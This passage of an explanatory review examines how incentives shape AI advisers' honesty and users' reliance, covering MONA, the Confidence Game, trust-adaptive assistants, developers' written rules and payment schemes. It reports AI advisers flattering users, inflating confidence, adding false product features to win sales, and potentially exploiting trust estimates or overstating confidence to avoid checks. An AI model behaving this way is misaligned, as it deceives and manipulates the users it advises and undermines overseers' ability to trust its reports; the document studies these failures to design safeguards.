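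MONA does not prevent flattery that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't solve sycophancy in single replies, and that a model still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each step. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2025 they considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

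MONA also conflicts with the method Liang and colleagues used to make a shopping assistant more honest, which was to have customers rate advice after seeing a simulated result. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a second, unchanging model did next, the loan model went back to hinting at nationality. Customers who see the result can catch a false claim about a television, but they may also reward an assistant for steering them towards a result that looks good. An overseer who judges the advice beforehand avoids rewarding that steering, but has to spot the false claim without seeing the result.

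### Why short-sighted advisers can be honest or dishonest

A short horizon had the opposite effect in the Confidence Game, where Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent always inflates its confidence once it is short-sighted enough. This is consistent with the case for MONA. An adviser that ignores the future has no reason to build or protect users' trust, so its behaviour depends on what it is rewarded for now.

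Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of success and can report either 15% or 85%. It cares only about the current round.

| What it is paid for now | If it reports 85% | If it reports 15% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fee of 2 for being hired | 2 | 0 | Lie |
| Accuracy, under the Brier score | −0.62 | −0.13 | Tell the truth |

Developers may therefore make an adviser worse if they shorten its planning horizon but still reward it when users accept its advice, because it no longer risks losing future business. They also need to change the immediate reward. The version of Buçinca and colleagues' system that improved accuracy considered only the current decision, but this did not cause the same problem because its reward depended on whether the person got that decision right.

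A company can also reintroduce a long horizon without meaning to. If it trains several versions of an assistant with MONA but releases the one users return to most, it is again selecting for whatever builds lasting reliance.

### Responding to too much or too little trust

An assistant could also try to correct users' trust instead of only raising it. Srinivasan and Thomason had an AI explain its reasons when users' trust was low and raise doubts about its answers when trust was high. The explanations improved the accuracy of laypeople's and doctors' final decisions by 10% to 19%, and raising doubts improved it by 8% to 20%.

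Explaining every answer helped less than timing the explanations, and it made doctors' diagnoses less accurate overall. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds didn't help; the AI was doing no extra processing during that time.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, 30 people used an assistant that adapted to their trust and 30 used one that did not. The results below are for questions where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

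| Result | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The assistant relied on people rating their trust in it after every question, which few users of a real assistant would do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of questions and answers, but the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none was good at detecting very high or very low trust. The assistant also treated high trust as a problem in itself, although high trust is reasonable when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

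An assistant that can estimate how much users trust it can also use that estimate to manipulate them. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against this and suggest telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust. An assistant rewarded when users follow its advice would explain itself to sceptical users but would not raise doubts with trusting ones. Auditors should therefore check whether an adaptive assistant ever lowers users' trust in it, since helping users who trust it too little is consistent with a design meant to serve users or one meant to get its advice followed.

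Rewarding an assistant for gaining trust, as some of the roboticists did, could make this imbalance worse.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies also write down how they want their assistants to treat reliance. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve their skills. Claude should also help people who rely on it for emotional support, while caring that they have other support in their lives.

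OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to avoid sycophancy and to express uncertainty when it matters. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people. This section discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These rules are more useful than a ban on reliance would be, because they consider what the user wants. But a model has to infer what someone would endorse on reflection, and a person who has become dependent on it may sincerely endorse that dependence. The rewards used in training can also override the rules. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

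Instructions alone worked poorly in Yang and colleagues' marketplace. They tried six ways of telling models to be honest, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. When they also told the models to win at all costs, 43% to 93% of the added features were still false. Only a warning about the reputation penalty made a substantial difference, and only for two of the four models. Companies can also train a model on their written rules instead of just putting them in a prompt, so this result doesn't show that such rules are useless. It does suggest checking whether a model still follows the rules when honesty would lose it a sale.

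### Paying people to use their own judgement

Users may follow advice too readily because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can happen even when people know exactly how accurate the AI is. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when:

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

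Suppose a correct decision earns £10, a mistake costs £10, and working out the answer takes effort worth £1. The last term is £1 ÷ £20, or five percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right only 76% of the time. A bonus of £1.25 for each correct answer they work out themselves would remove the bias, because they would earn it 80% of the time, averaging £1, which matches the effort.

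Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, people saw the AI's answer and confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the task themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

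| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| "Solved" the task but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Paying the bonus on every picture made people look much more independent without improving their answers. Some admitted that they chose to solve tasks they would otherwise have left to the AI, just for the money. Giving the same answer as the AI doesn't prove that someone copied it, since both may have been right, but the large increase suggests that many did.

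The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to the pictures where people could improve on the AI's answer. The overall gain was only one percentage point, and people found the task more demanding and finished fewer pictures. They also accepted the AI's answer less often on pictures where the AI tends to do better, although their accuracy there rose. The method depends on the AI reporting its confidence honestly, and an adviser that gains from being followed could avoid triggering the bonus by overstating its confidence. An employer could pay staff this bonus, but people who use a chatbot at home have no one to pay it.

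### Seeing results and getting a second opinion

Quick feedback makes users more cautious about bad advisers, as Jones and colleagues found when they showed some participants the correct answers. An assistant could keep a record of its predictions and later ask the user how each one turned out. This would work for delivery times and restaurant choices, but much less well for career decisions.

Feedback is also slow to expose small exaggerations. Lovén and Tarkoma note that halving an exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of results needed to detect it. If 100 results were enough to expose an adviser that overstates its chances by 20 percentage points, a five-point overstatement would take about 1,600. Few people ask one assistant that many comparable questions, but a company or regulator could combine results from many users.

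Users can get a second opinion immediately, and it helps most when it rests on independent evidence. But it can also increase the first adviser's incentive to build trust beyond its accuracy, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model.

Comparing many advisers could reveal exaggeration that a user would miss in one. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, every agent with a real chance between 40% and 70% reports exactly 70%, so a regulator who collected hundreds of independent reports would notice far too many at that figure. But if every adviser added ten percentage points, their reports would look like honest reports about easier tasks. Detecting the pattern also changes nothing unless someone penalises the advisers. Having many advisers to choose from also lets people keep asking until one gives them the answer they want.

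### Disclosing the adviser's interest

Telling people that an adviser profits from its recommendation is an unreliable safeguard, because it can make them more likely to comply. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this in six experiments with human advisers, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). Disclosure lowered people's trust in the advice, but they also felt pressure to help the adviser get what they now knew the adviser wanted. For example, a patient who learns that a doctor earns a fee for enrolling people in a trial may find it more awkward to refuse.

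The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A shop with an AI adviser could put the notice about commission outside the chat and let customers cancel an order the next day.

People may feel less obliged to please a chatbot than a doctor sitting opposite them, and they usually decide alone. The experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain with a chatbot. It might be stronger for a companion app that users regard as a friend, especially if the app itself tells them that it earns money when they buy.

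Even a disclosure that creates no pressure gives users limited help. They learn that the adviser has a reason to mislead them, but not which of its recommendations are bad. In the Confidence Game, an engineer who knew that the agent often bluffed still couldn't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones.
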